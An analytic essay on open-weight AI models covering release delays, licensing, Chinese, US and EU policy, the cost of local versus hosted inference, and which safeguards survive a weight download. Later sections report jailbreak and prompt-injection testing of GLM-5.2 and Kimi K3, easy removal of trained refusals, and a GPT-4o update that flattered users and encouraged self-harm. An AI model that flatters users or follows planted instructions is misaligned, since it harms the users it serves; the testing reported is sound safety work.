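A delay like this gives partners time to use the new model to find and report software flaws before attackers can download it. It also lets the developer train the model to refuse more requests and check how easily testers get around those refusals. But less than two weeks is short for a maintainer to write a fix and for every user to install it. The delay was also too short for CAISI's findings to influence the release, since CAISI published them on 17 September, 23 days after the upload.

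The delay gave Z.ai no control over the model after publication, as the company acknowledged. Its screening, monitoring and verified tier work only on services that choose to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep vetting users for as long as they offer their strongest hacking models. The delay also did not remove the dangerous ability, since CAISI still judged the published model the best open-weight one for hacking. By 2 September Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3, and other people had posted compressed versions that need less memory.

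The licence closely follows the MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model, and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition exempts finished products that contain the model and gateways that only relay requests to other hosts. It applies to the biggest cloud companies but not to small hosts. As a safety measure, it seems to target the wrong companies, because a company like Amazon already has abuse detection and some smaller hosts log nothing. It does give Z.ai some bargaining power over the companies most able to take its customers.

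### Beijing's support and its new lever

Xi Jinping strongly backed open models in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a few days after Kimi K3's launch. He also called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning of risks, and said AI must always remain under human control.

ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what the speech meant for developers. Ottinger took it partly as reassurance for researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on the technology billionaire Jack Ma. Aqib Zakaria thought Xi might be warning companies that wanted to close their models. Jordan Schneider, the newsletter's host, was wary of the promises. He compared the speech to one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea. Schneider suspected that support for openness might peak before a Chinese developer built a model like Anthropic's Mythos, and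 that Beijing might change its mind once one did.

A month later, GLM-5.3 partly tested that prediction. By Z.ai's figures, it matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, and the release went ahead. It is unclear whether officials examined the model. Zakaria doubts that China's model regulators check for hacking or biological capabilities. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, thinks the regulators are in close enough contact with developers to know roughly what is coming.

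In October the government proposed a more formal means of control. Draft export rules published on the 16th list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. These terms are favourable, but if the final rules require even a simplified licence for new weights, officials could delay or refuse a release without announcing a change in policy towards openness. The draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared.

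### Washington's mixed signals

The Trump administration supports open-weight models but worries about Chinese ones. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government can test advanced models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt. The programme therefore omits the models that developers cannot fix or withdraw after launch. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called the exemption a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption may not be permanent, since Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an open-weight model could still face review after a leap in capability.

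In July the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, and Anthropic declined. The signatures are weak evidence of what each company wants, because according to The Decoder's summary of the same New York Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft and Google also sell access to open models through their clouds.

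The US government's support for American open models has been largely verbal. A White House list of 15 critical technologies left them out (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). However, Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance intervened in November to have Nvidia's board reinstate Jensen Huang after a scandal, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* (The Straits Times).

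In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement would apply to companies like Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

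The other came from two House committees, which had investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash. Their Republican chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open models more access to computing power. Uren (*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026) finds their report vague about the security risks but strongly supports its call to build up American alternatives. If Congress followed that advice, it would add to the worldwide supply of capable weights. Restrictions on American customers would weaken one of Chinese developers' reasons to publish, but would not stop them.

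As of early December, none of this had limited the publishing of weights. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Meta, Nvidia and four other companies that signed an accord with the administration agreed to hire outside auditors to check model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Audits and reporting duties could make American companies more cautious about releases, particularly if they expect a court to ask later what they knew about a model's dangers.

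### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, though they must still summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

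The largest open models probably cross that threshold of 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach it after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly that many in 2024. A developer that finds the rules too burdensome can refuse to license its model to Europeans, as Meta did with the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. That limits lawful use in Europe, but the files remain available elsewhere.

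### What would stop the supply

The lag depends on the best open model, so if one developer stops publishing weights, the lag grows much only if no other developer is close behind. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 roughly tied on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August, and either model's developer could have stopped then without changing the lag much. By 3 December, the leading open models were less evenly matched. Without any Chinese models, the lag that day would have been nearly six months instead of three, according to Raschka's figures.

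The supply of near-frontier weights would end only if Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Mistral all stopped publishing them, along with Alibaba if it now publishes its best models. Two governments and one French company, Mistral, could be enough to end it, because one order from Beijing could stop all four Chinese companies and an American law could stop Meta and Amazon. This makes a complete stop more likely than if the developers decided independently. In that case, if each of the seven had a 50% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them would stop would be under 1%.

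Beijing would be most likely to restrict open releases if an open Chinese model caused serious damage inside China or to one of its partners, or officials decided that a model was too useful to share. Zhang describes a future in which the state takes first use of an exceptional model, partly nationalises its developer and permits only a weakened public version. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave this a 15% chance. Commercial pressure alone would end open releases only if several developers found that closed models paid better, or ran out of money, at about the same time. That seems less likely while Amazon and Nvidia can profit from open models without selling access to them.

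If every developer had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, the lag behind the frontier would grow from 93 days to 458, or about 15 months, within a year. That figure would overstate how far behind the available models were, because anyone with enough compute and skill could keep improving weights that were already published. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at building exploits without training a new base model, and Anysphere built its own commercial coding model from Kimi K2.5.

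## Whether hosted services will displace local models

As long as companies keep publishing weights, people can run a model themselves or send requests to someone else's server. Most use will probably stay on servers, because a server shared by many people produces text far more cheaply than a private machine that is idle most of the day. But any company that hosts open weights can offer the same saving, so the saving does not favour closed models. Large organisations with steady traffic can also get much of the saving on their own hardware.

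Goedecke, in *No, local models will not win*, makes the case for hosting bluntly, predicting that most AI computation will happen in data centres however strong open-weight models get. The stronger claim, that hosted *proprietary* services will dominate, needs four premises:

1. The best models are too large for private hardware.
2. Shared servers produce tokens more cheaply than private machines.
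3. People pay for the strongest model they can get.
4. Services come with tools, reliability and support that a bare set of weights lacks.

Model size and server costs affect where both open and closed models run. Only people's willingness to pay for the best model, and the tools built around it, could give closed models an advantage over hosted open ones.

Both sides also argue from history. Haldar, in *The case against local LLMs*, points out that early factories generated their own electricity and soon switched to a central grid. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* compares AI with computing, which moved from institutions' mainframes to personal machines. The electricity comparison fits better if AI has a power station's economies of scale, and that depends mostly on how chips use memory.

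### Which models fit on a private machine

A mixture-of-experts model must fit entirely in fast memory, because different tokens use different parameters. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, holds 32 gigabytes, so just storing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 49 of them. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and that Mozilla's configuration for serving K3 lists 64 or more.

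Reading the weights from disk as the model runs would be too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion active parameters for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds to read them.

K3 needs a full cluster of data-centre chips, which Goedecke says is true of all current frontier models, including open ones. GLM-5.3, which roughly tied with K3 on general ability in August 2026, can run on less if it is compressed. The full model takes up 1.5 terabytes, but other people have made smaller versions by storing each parameter in fewer bits. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, lists a 4-bit version of 467 gigabytes, which just fits on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000. The smallest version needs 217 gigabytes and loses a lot of quality. So a well-off enthusiast can run a model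 of this class at home, with some loss of quality, but most people can't.

Most private machines run much smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. On one general index, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months before. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

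Epoch AI had not updated that estimate by late November 2026, and other evidence suggests the lag has grown. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model of any size three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best on a single GPU (the chip that runs most AI models) was 23 points below. Some data-centre GPUs have several times the memory of a gaming card, so the gap on home hardware may be larger still. The biggest open models have grown to trillions of parameters, while the best gaming card has stayed at 32 gigabytes of memory.

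Even an optimistic forecast by an advocate of local AI implies a long lag behind closed models. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 was four to six months behind closed models in government tests. If Osman is right, a gaming card in late 2027 will run models about as capable as the closed models of roughly two years earlier. Models that run on one card therefore probably lag closed models by one to two years, though no recent study has measured this directly.

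Small models are also especially weak in factual knowledge. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* (2026), an essay by someone who runs a model on a home server, cites a test of 1,400 obscure questions in which factual knowledge rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Training can fit reasoning methods into a small model more easily than facts. The essay estimates that models of 27 to 30 billion parameters can handle about 80% of daily work with AI agents, provided a person supervises and can fill the gaps. Web search could also fill some of them, but not on an offline machine.

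A user who needs a larger model for a short time can rent the hardware. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a study of the cost of running one's own AI servers, uses a rate of $6.98 an hour for a single GPU. Eight would cost about $56 an hour, and GB300s may well cost more. The size of the best models therefore limits year-round use at home much more than a few hours of private use on rented hardware.

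### Why a shared server is cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. If a model has 40 billion active parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, the chip reads 20 gigabytes per token, so a machine that reads 500 gigabytes a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second. The calculations take much less time, so the processor spends most of each second waiting for data.

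A server can use each reading for many people at once, which engineers call batching. It loads a parameter and applies it to the next token of every request in the batch. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) starts from the simplest case, in which one chip runs a model that uses all its parameters for every token and the conversations are short. In that case,

chip time per token = max(pN / bB, 2N / C).

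Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes each one takes up, and b is the number of requests in the batch. Each second, the chip reads B bytes and performs C operations. The left-hand term is the time spent reading, divided among the requests in the batch. The right-hand term is the time spent calculating, at about two operations per parameter.

Doubling the number of requests in a batch halves the chip time per token until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. This happens at a batch size of b = pC / 2B, where p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of operations the chip performs per second, and B is the number of bytes it reads per second. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so its limit is roughly 300 requests. A person using the chip alone,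 one request at a time, would use about 300 times as much chip time per token as one of 300 people sharing it.

The saving is smaller in practice. The server also has to read each user's conversation so far, and it can't share that work between users. Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches, because different requests use different parameters. A busy server running K3.1 Pro at 4 bits would read nearly all of its 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1.4 terabytes, at every step. With 1,000 requests in the batch, that is 1.4 gigabytes per token, compared with 52 gigabytes for someone running the model alone, which is a 37-fold saving.

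Goedecke estimates that running a model locally takes about 30 times the resources of running it in a data centre, partly because data-centre chips are more efficient. Goedecke calculates that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as many operations as a gaming card for the same electricity and reads memory almost four times as fast.

Home users can do some batching too. The essay on "local LLMs" describes a home server with two RTX 5090s running Qwen3.8-27B. With eight requests at once, it produced 141 tokens a second for each, or 1,128 in total. If the cards had to read the whole model again for every token, they could produce at most about 265 a second, even at 4 bits per parameter. Someone running several coding agents at once therefore wastes less of the machine's capacity than someone chatting with one model.

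A private machine also handles long prompts better than the 25-token example implies. It has the whole prompt in advance, so it can process many prompt tokens each time it reads the model's weights. It only has to work one token at a time when it generates the answer.

### What a token costs at home

A machine that generates 25 tokens a second would produce about 2.4 billion tokens if it ran continuously for three years. If the machine cost $10,000, the hardware cost would be about $4.20 per million tokens, excluding electricity. If it were busy only 5% of the time, that cost would rise to about $85.

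Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second and could produce up to 60 tokens a second in the same example. The table compares these cases with two real set-ups and spreads the price of each machine over three years. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that an organisation could run Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, at 800 tokens a second on 16 older Nvidia data-centre chips costing $240,000.

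| Machine and model | Price | Cost per million output tokens, constant use | Cost with less use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at 500 GB/s, 40 billion active parameters | $10,000 | $4.20 | $85 at 5% use |
| Same example at 1.2 TB/s | $10,000 | $1.80 | $35 at 5% use |
| 16 A100 chips, Kimi K2 | $240,000 | $3.20 | $13 if busy 176 hours a month |
| Two RTX 5090s, Qwen3.8-27B | $6,000 to $8,000 | About $0.06 to $0.07 | $2.40 to $3.20 at the owner's actual use |

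These figures count only the tokens the model writes, and treat its reading of prompts as free.

Five per cent is not an unusually low level of use. In mpt.solutions' *Local LLM vs cloud API at 12 months*, the owner of a $3,349 Mac mini found from its logs that it was busy 1.7% of the time over three weeks. It received about 1,440 requests a day, but nearly all came from a program checking once a minute that the machine was still on. At 1.7% use, the hardware would cost about $7.60 per hour of real work over three years. The owner estimates that a private machine is cheaper than a cloud API above roughly 40% sustained use.

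Electricity matters most on inefficient machines. The Mac mini uses about $23 worth a year. *The Economics of Owning Your Own Inference*, an account of two home machines, found that an older server drew 340 watts when idle, which cost $462 a year. Including idle power, the paper put the cost of running a small 8-billion-parameter model at $0.90 to $1.28 per million tokens, more than every hosted service charged for the same model.

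Hosted prices in August 2026 were mostly below these costs. The essay on "local LLMs" cites a median of $0.53 per million tokens for open-weight models and $3.00 for closed ones, each averaged over input and output. But OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The $10,000 machine in the example costs 3.5 times as much per output token as Luna when it runs constantly, and 70 times as much at 5% use. The model it runs may be better than Luna, so the comparison is rough.

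#### When a private machine does pay

The two-card home server is a useful exception because its owner measured the traffic. Each day it reads about 224 million input tokens, of which 182 million repeat text it has already processed, and writes 2.25 million. If Luna charged a tenth of the usual price for repeated input, a common discount, the same traffic would cost about $440 a month. The server costs $167 to $222 a month spread over three years, plus electricity. So it is cheaper than paying a hosted service by the token, even though it is busy for less than four hours a day.

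But the owner could have bought a subscription. The essay says plans from Z.ai and Ollama, at $80 and $100 a month, easily covered a heavy programming workload of 835 million tokens a month. DeepSeek's per-token charges for the same work would have been between $400 and $1,601. The essay calculates that the home server would take 25 to 33 years to pay for itself compared with a $200 subscription, assuming it saves only about $20 a month. If a 27-billion-parameter model could replace the whole subscription, the server would save nearly $190 a month and pay for itself in about three years.

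The essay's electricity estimate of $11 a month is also too low, since it covers only the hours of heavy work. Including an idle draw of 100 watts would roughly double it, though the total would still be far less than the $50 to $300 a month Goedecke expects for a home set-up.

Private hardware also compares poorly with subscriptions on cost at larger scales. A server with eight H200 chips running GLM-5.2 would pay for itself in under three months if it replaced one pattern of pay-per-token use, but would take 22 to 27 years if it replaced 29 subscriptions. Providers can sell subscriptions cheaply partly because many subscribers use much less than their limit, and some providers may also be selling below cost. Prices can rise, as they did in August when DeepSeek raised its list price for output to 2.3 to 4.6 times the old one.

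Businesses with steady traffic have the strongest financial case for running their own models, because they can fill large batches. *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, from the American insurer GEICO, compares self-hosting to renting a car, which is cheaper than paying for each ride only if you drive a lot. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* finds that running Mixtral, an older Mistral model, on one's own server costs less than the cheaper closed services above about 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or 130,000 to 170,000 a day. For models that fit on one GPU, the threshold was below one request a second if the company already had the GPU. The paper leaves out discounts for repeated input, bulk jobs and large contracts, all of which would raise these thresholds.

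*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a production assistant running on its operator's own hardware costs about $200,000 a year in hardware and power, compared with $6 million for a closed model at list price. The $200,000 excludes engineers' pay, development and shared infrastructure. The 30-fold difference combines the savings from using an open model with the savings from owning the machines. At August's typical discount of 82% from the closed price, paying a host to run an open model would have cost about $1.1 million. Owning the hardware would then save at most a factor of about five, and less once the excluded costs are counted.

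Smaller private tests give similar results. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated that an RTX 5090 handling a million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself in one comparison with a cloud service. At 30 million tokens a day, which the paper describes as typical of a small team, it would take about 292 days.

#### Falling prices

Whether buying hardware saves money also depends on what hosted services will charge later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Someone who buys a machine gives up those future price cuts.

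Suppose a machine replaces hosted use that would cost $S a year at today's price, and that price falls steadily by a factor of g each year. Even if the machine lasts forever, it can save at most $S / ln g in total. With g = 5, this is 0.62 of a year's spending at today's price, or about seven and a half months' worth. A machine that costs more than that would never pay for itself.

This exaggerates the disadvantage, because the owner can download better models too. Prices fall partly because newer models do more with fewer parameters, and those models also make an old machine more useful. Buyers also tend to move to stronger models instead of paying less for the same one. The essay on "local LLMs" reports that prices for mid-tier models fell by only 36% in a year. If prices kept falling at that rate, a machine could save up to 2.3 years of today's spending.

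### Why this favours hosting more than closed models

None of these savings depends on keeping the weights secret. A company that hosts Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can batch requests as OpenAI does, and it competes with other hosts that offer the same model. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

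Competition between hosts keeps prices low. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models to be 70 to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal ability. According to the November report by two House committees, which Uren cites, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That comparison doesn't hold ability constant, so the two studies are a better guide to how much openness itself lowers prices.

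Hosted open models also give users less reason to own hardware. If a company wants a cheap, adjustable model that no single developer can withdraw, it can get one from a host without buying chips. This could move a lot of use from closed to open models while leaving nearly all of it on servers that someone could monitor.

### Do people pay for the best model?

Goedecke argues that people use the strongest model in their price range. GPT-4 was good enough to build useful tools around, but hardly anyone would choose it today. Goedecke expects that by the time a laptop can run something like GPT-5.6 Sol, people will find such a model too weak to be useful.

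The qualification about price makes this claim hard to refute, since someone who picks a weaker model to save money is also choosing the best in their price range. OpenRouter's data show people both choosing weaker models to save money and paying more for stronger ones. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about a fifth of use there but earned about 4% of revenue, according to Business Standard. Closed models cost nearly six times as much per request.

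When Mozilla announced its July 2026 report, it paired that 4% with the statement that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage". The one-third figure is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, after the months in which they earned 4%. OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and it attracts developers who like to compare models.

Open models' share of tokens has grown quickly since then. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. In one week that month, Chinese open-weight models processed 40 trillion tokens there, and American models processed under 10 trillion. Among American users, 60% of tokens went to open-weight models, according to the House report.

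Token counts exaggerate popularity because a coding agent uses far more tokens than a person asking a question. Closed models still led by number of requests in June, with Google alone at 28.7%. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had been first for 51 weeks. The growth of open models on OpenRouter therefore does not come only from a few agents with long prompts.

Closed models probably still earn most of the revenue, even if open models handle most of the traffic. If 60% of tokens go to open models at $0.53 per million and 40% go to closed ones at $3.00, open models earn about a fifth of the revenue. This is only an illustration, because the median model's price may be far from what the average customer pays.

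Users don't appear to be loyal to either open or closed models. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 50% used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Ars Technica that organisations decide separately for each workload whether to pay for a closed model. Market shares in one marketplace moved with relative price and ability, according to one of the studies Björkegren cites. People seem to pay for the best model when a mistake would be expensive and otherwise choose a cheaper one.

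That leaves room for local models on easier work. The 2025 study *Intelligence per Watt* compared small models on personal hardware with frontier models in data centres. According to a post of the same name by Tunguz, the best local model did at least as well as a frontier model on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. But getting one answer right is much easier than finishing a long task, and most of the recent growth in AI spending has come from agents that do long tasks.

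Programmers' experience fits this division. Willison quotes Georgi Gerganov, who founded the project behind much of the software for running models at home. Gerganov had used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 almost daily for a month and a half, but for "small mundane tasks".

Local and hosted models can also work together. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) proposes using the idle AI chips in millions of laptops for the requests they can handle and sending the rest to data centres. Goedecke thinks that within five years, most AI use may well involve a small model on a phone or laptop that handles the conversation and passes nearly all the difficult work to a server. Local models would then be widespread, but providers would still see the requests that need the most capable AI.

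### Tools, support and control

Closed services have an advantage in the software around the model. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They credited Anthropic's tools, such as Claude Code, and also thought benchmarks were an imperfect guide to real work. Mozilla's July report describes a case in which an independent tool beat an AI company's own coding tool by almost 22 percentage points, using the same company's model. Within two months, the company had adapted its tool to its newest model and overtaken the best independent tool.

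Companies also find open models harder to put into use. In Mozilla's survey, 63% of organisations that had adopted closed models had got them into production, compared with 51% for open models. The difference was almost entirely among larger companies:

| Company size | Closed models in production | Open models in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 employees | 54% | 53% |
| Over 1,000 employees | 73% | 57% |

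Mozilla's explanation is that large companies can buy support for closed models, while the market for supporting open ones is less mature. Respondents named infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as challenges with open models more often than poor model performance (17%). Projects with help from an established technology vendor reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house.

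The vendor figures may reflect which kinds of company hire vendors as much as the help vendors give. The survey also counts hosted open models as "open", and the result for in-house projects suggests that running a model privately is harder than the overall 51% implies. That difficulty could ease faster than the economics of batching change, because hosts and software companies can sell the missing support.

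People who run their own models often want control more than savings. Among developers who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy. A local model also works without an internet connection and stays the same until its owner changes it. In August 2026, a developer found that Claude Code had been treating a "high" setting as "low" for some users, and an Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company was running an experiment. The owner of the home server cites this as a reason to prefer a model stored on one's own disk.

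Closed models can also become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did for about 20 days after the US government's order in June. An organisation could have protected itself by using an open model through two or three hosts, without running anything locally. Only secrecy from every provider, offline use and complete control of the software require private hardware. Some hospitals, banks and governments need these and will pay extra for them. But hosts can win over customers with less strict requirements by fixing model versions in contracts and storing no prompts.

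### Three companies and the use nobody can count

The House committees' report describes in more detail why businesses choose open weights. Airbnb told investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, and said it treated their outputs as untrusted and checked the model files for tampering. Both companies and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

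These large technology companies can adapt a model with their own data, so they are not typical. Their choices may also change. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The investigation did not compare the cost of private hardware with that of hosted services, which would have been the most useful evidence on whether companies like these will move their models in-house.

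The committees also found that the use of Chinese models in the American economy was widespread but hard to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They warned that data from gateways such as OpenRouter could "drastically understate" this use, because a model on a company's own servers leaves no record there. OpenRouter's figures also leave out most use of closed models, including the ChatGPT app and direct contracts with developers. They are a poor guide even to hosted open models, since Fireworks alone processes about as many tokens in a day as Chinese open models did on OpenRouter in a week.

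Download counts are a poor measure of private use, because someone may test a downloaded model and delete it the same evening, or one download may supply a company with thousands of employees. GLM-5.3's early download count therefore gives almost no idea of how many people were using it privately.

Private use could be large without anyone noticing. About 180,000 home servers as busy as the one with two RTX 5090s would process as many tokens as Fireworks. That many machines may exist, since the cards are ordinary gaming hardware, but few owners are likely to keep them so busy. If most are more like the Mac mini that was busy 1.7% of the time, private use is a tiny part of the total, and the economics make this more likely for individuals. Prices and usage records don't provide a reliable estimate for companies with their own servers.

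## Which protections survive a download

Most protections around a hosted model work only while somebody controls the server. Once the weights are published, those protections no longer apply to anyone running a private copy, and the only ones left are what training put into the model or kept out of it. Trained refusals are easy to remove. Knowledge left out of training is harder to add, at least for biology in small models, but nobody has shown that this holds for hacking.

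### Protections that depend on a server

A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up control of the copies, as AISI notes. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but everyone who had it could keep using and sharing it.

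Stopping a running agent also requires control of the server. An agent sends the model a new request after each action, so a provider can end an attack halfway by refusing the next request. When the model runs on a private machine, only someone who controls that machine can refuse requests.

| Protection | Closed model on its developer's server | Open weights on another company's server | Open weights on a private machine |
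|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The developer runs them | The host can add its own | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer's job | The host's choice; a banned user can go elsewhere | None |
| Later repairs | Reach every user | Reach that host's customers | Only if the user wants them |
| Halting an agent | The developer can | The host can | Only whoever controls the machine |
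| Withdrawal | Ends public access | Ends access through that host | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | Stay, though some prompts get past them | Stay in the version the host runs | The user can remove them |
| Knowledge left out of training | Stays out unless a user supplies it | Stays out unless a user supplies it | The user can supply it or train it back in |

Hosts of open models can restore much of this for their own customers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could run it in front of Kimi K3, much as Anthropic runs classifiers in front of Claude. But hosts decide how much to do, and some do very little.

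Sites that distribute weights have even less control. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Researchers are developing watermarks and statistical tests that could identify one model as a modified copy of another. These would help track how models spread, but wouldn't reveal what someone does with a private copy.

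A developer could keep some control by publishing only part of a model and running the rest on its own servers. This is slow, because the two parts have to communicate for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. But existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues treat both as possible steps before a full release, like Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3. Neither step gives the developer any control after the full release.

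### What published models refuse

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, often easily, according to AISI. Refusals still matter for hosted copies and for people who don't bother to alter the model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an exploit without an openly malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network either. They published no results on how K3 handles biology requests.

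GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI ran the American models with their providers' classifiers on and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone running it privately would. The comparison shows what users would encounter in each setup, but not how much of the difference comes from refusal training.

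In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused more in CAISI's hacking test, possibly because every request there stated a bad purpose.

American developers' models have also rarely refused hacking tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss refused long-form questions about creating biological threats but never refused a hacking exercise. OpenAI's closed o3 refused hacking exercises only 0.7% of the time. Security staff and criminals often ask for the same work, so a model that always refused to build exploits would refuse defenders too.

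Some protections in the weights should survive a download because the user wants them. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was handling for a user. None of the publicly known attacks worked, though the model was easier to hijack than American closed models when CAISI searched automatically for new attacks. Someone running GLM-5.2 privately has no reason to remove this resistance. Refusals are different because they protect other people from the user, and a user who intends harm will want to remove them.

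### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor and encourages safeguards before release, according to Özcan and colleagues. One such safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

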